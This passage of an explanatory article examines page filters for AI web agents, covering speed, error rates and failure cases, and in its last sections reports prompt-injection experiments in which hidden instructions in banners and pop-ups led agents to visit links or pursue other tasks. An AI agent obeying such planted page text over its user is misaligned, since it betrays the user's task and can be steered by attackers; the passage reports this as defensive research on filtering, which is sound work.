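Even the savings depend on the filter. A second study, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), applied several filters to full HTML pages. A complete step with an untrimmed page took 66 seconds. FocusAgent's filter, here running on a much larger model, took 106 seconds just to trim the page, and Prune4Web's took 28. A program optimised in advance for the benchmark trimmed a page in 0.1 seconds and cut the whole step to 30 seconds, but the agent kept only 84% of its original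 success rate.

### How often can a filter be wrong?

A small error rate adds up over a task. Suppose a task needs 20 elements and the filter keeps each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 survive is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so in a third of such tasks the agent loses something it needs. Prune4Web's fine-tuned filter kept the right element among its top 20 in about 97.5% of cases, which would give 0.60. With GPT-4o writing the keywords, the rate was 85.6%, which would give 0.04. To preserve all 20 elements in 95% of tasks, a filter would have to keep each one with probability 0.997.

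The calculation assumes 20 elements that the agent can't do without, but many elements turn out to be replaceable. In their second study, Enomoto and colleagues took successful attempts, removed the parts of the page that the agent had named as relevant to its next action, and let the agent continue. On WorkArena, the task failed in both of two reruns at only 81 of 321 steps, or about a quarter. At those steps, the smallest set of parts whose removal still caused failure averaged about two parts. By this estimate, a ten-step task has about 10 × ¼ × 2 = 5 parts that the agent can't do without, which changes the result of the calculation to 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. A task would need about 40 steps to have 20 such parts.

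The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the filter will probably delete the same element again when the page and the instruction stay the same. If they were independent, the agent could recover most deleted elements by looking again. An element would be missing from both looks with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, and with probability 0.99, none of the 20 would be missing from both.

Kerboua and colleagues found that the filter sometimes removed content the agent needed. In a task to order an iPad mini, it kept the product's listing but dropped the "Preview" button that reveals the colour and storage options. The agent kept scrolling for them until it ran out of steps. Of the 15 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed only without the filter, about 9 failed with it because of this kind of repetition. In another group of tasks, the filter deleted the values in a chart because the page stored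 them as image descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered these tasks in one step from the full page, but with the filter it used all 15 steps and failed.

Kerboua and colleagues tried a gentler filter that left the identifier and type of every deleted line in place, so that the agent could still tell that a button existed. The success rate was 53.9%, about the same as without a filter, but the text shrank by only 22%, too little to justify filtering.

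### When the distractor reaches the filter

The clearest evidence that filtering can reduce distraction comes from deliberate attacks. Kerboua and colleagues added hidden instructions to the pages of 114 WebArena tasks, in banners or pop-ups. They also added a warning about attacks to the prompts of the filtered version. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, the results were:

| Attack | Attack succeeds, no filter | Attack succeeds, filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, filter |
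|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Banner with a link to visit | 32.4% | 0.9% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| Banner with a similar task | 66.4% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| Pop-up with a link to visit | 90.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The warning alone doesn't explain the improvement, since an agent with a warning but no filter still fell for 73.4% of the pop-ups. Deleting the banners worked well because the agent didn't need to touch them. The filter even removed banners that proposed a task similar to the user's, which a filter based on relevance might be expected to keep.

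Deleting the pop-ups from the agent's description of the page stopped the attacks, but the pop-ups stayed open on the real page and blocked every click. The hidden instructions were inside the close button, so the filter removed the button along with them. Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing only the malicious text and keeping the button.

A filter that reads the page can be misled by it. The few attacks that got past the filter were mostly on pages with almost no other content, such as a "not found" page, where the filter had little else to return. Prune4Web's keyword model is less exposed to this problem because it receives only the sub-task, although the planner that writes the sub-task also receives the screenshot.

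Keyword filtering can also fail, because it selects text that resembles the instruction, which may not be the text that matters to the task. If the keywords are "buy" and "laptop", the filter on a long page would keep an advertisement that reads "Buy a laptop today" and delete a warning that reads "Your card will be charged twice", because the warning contains neither keyword.
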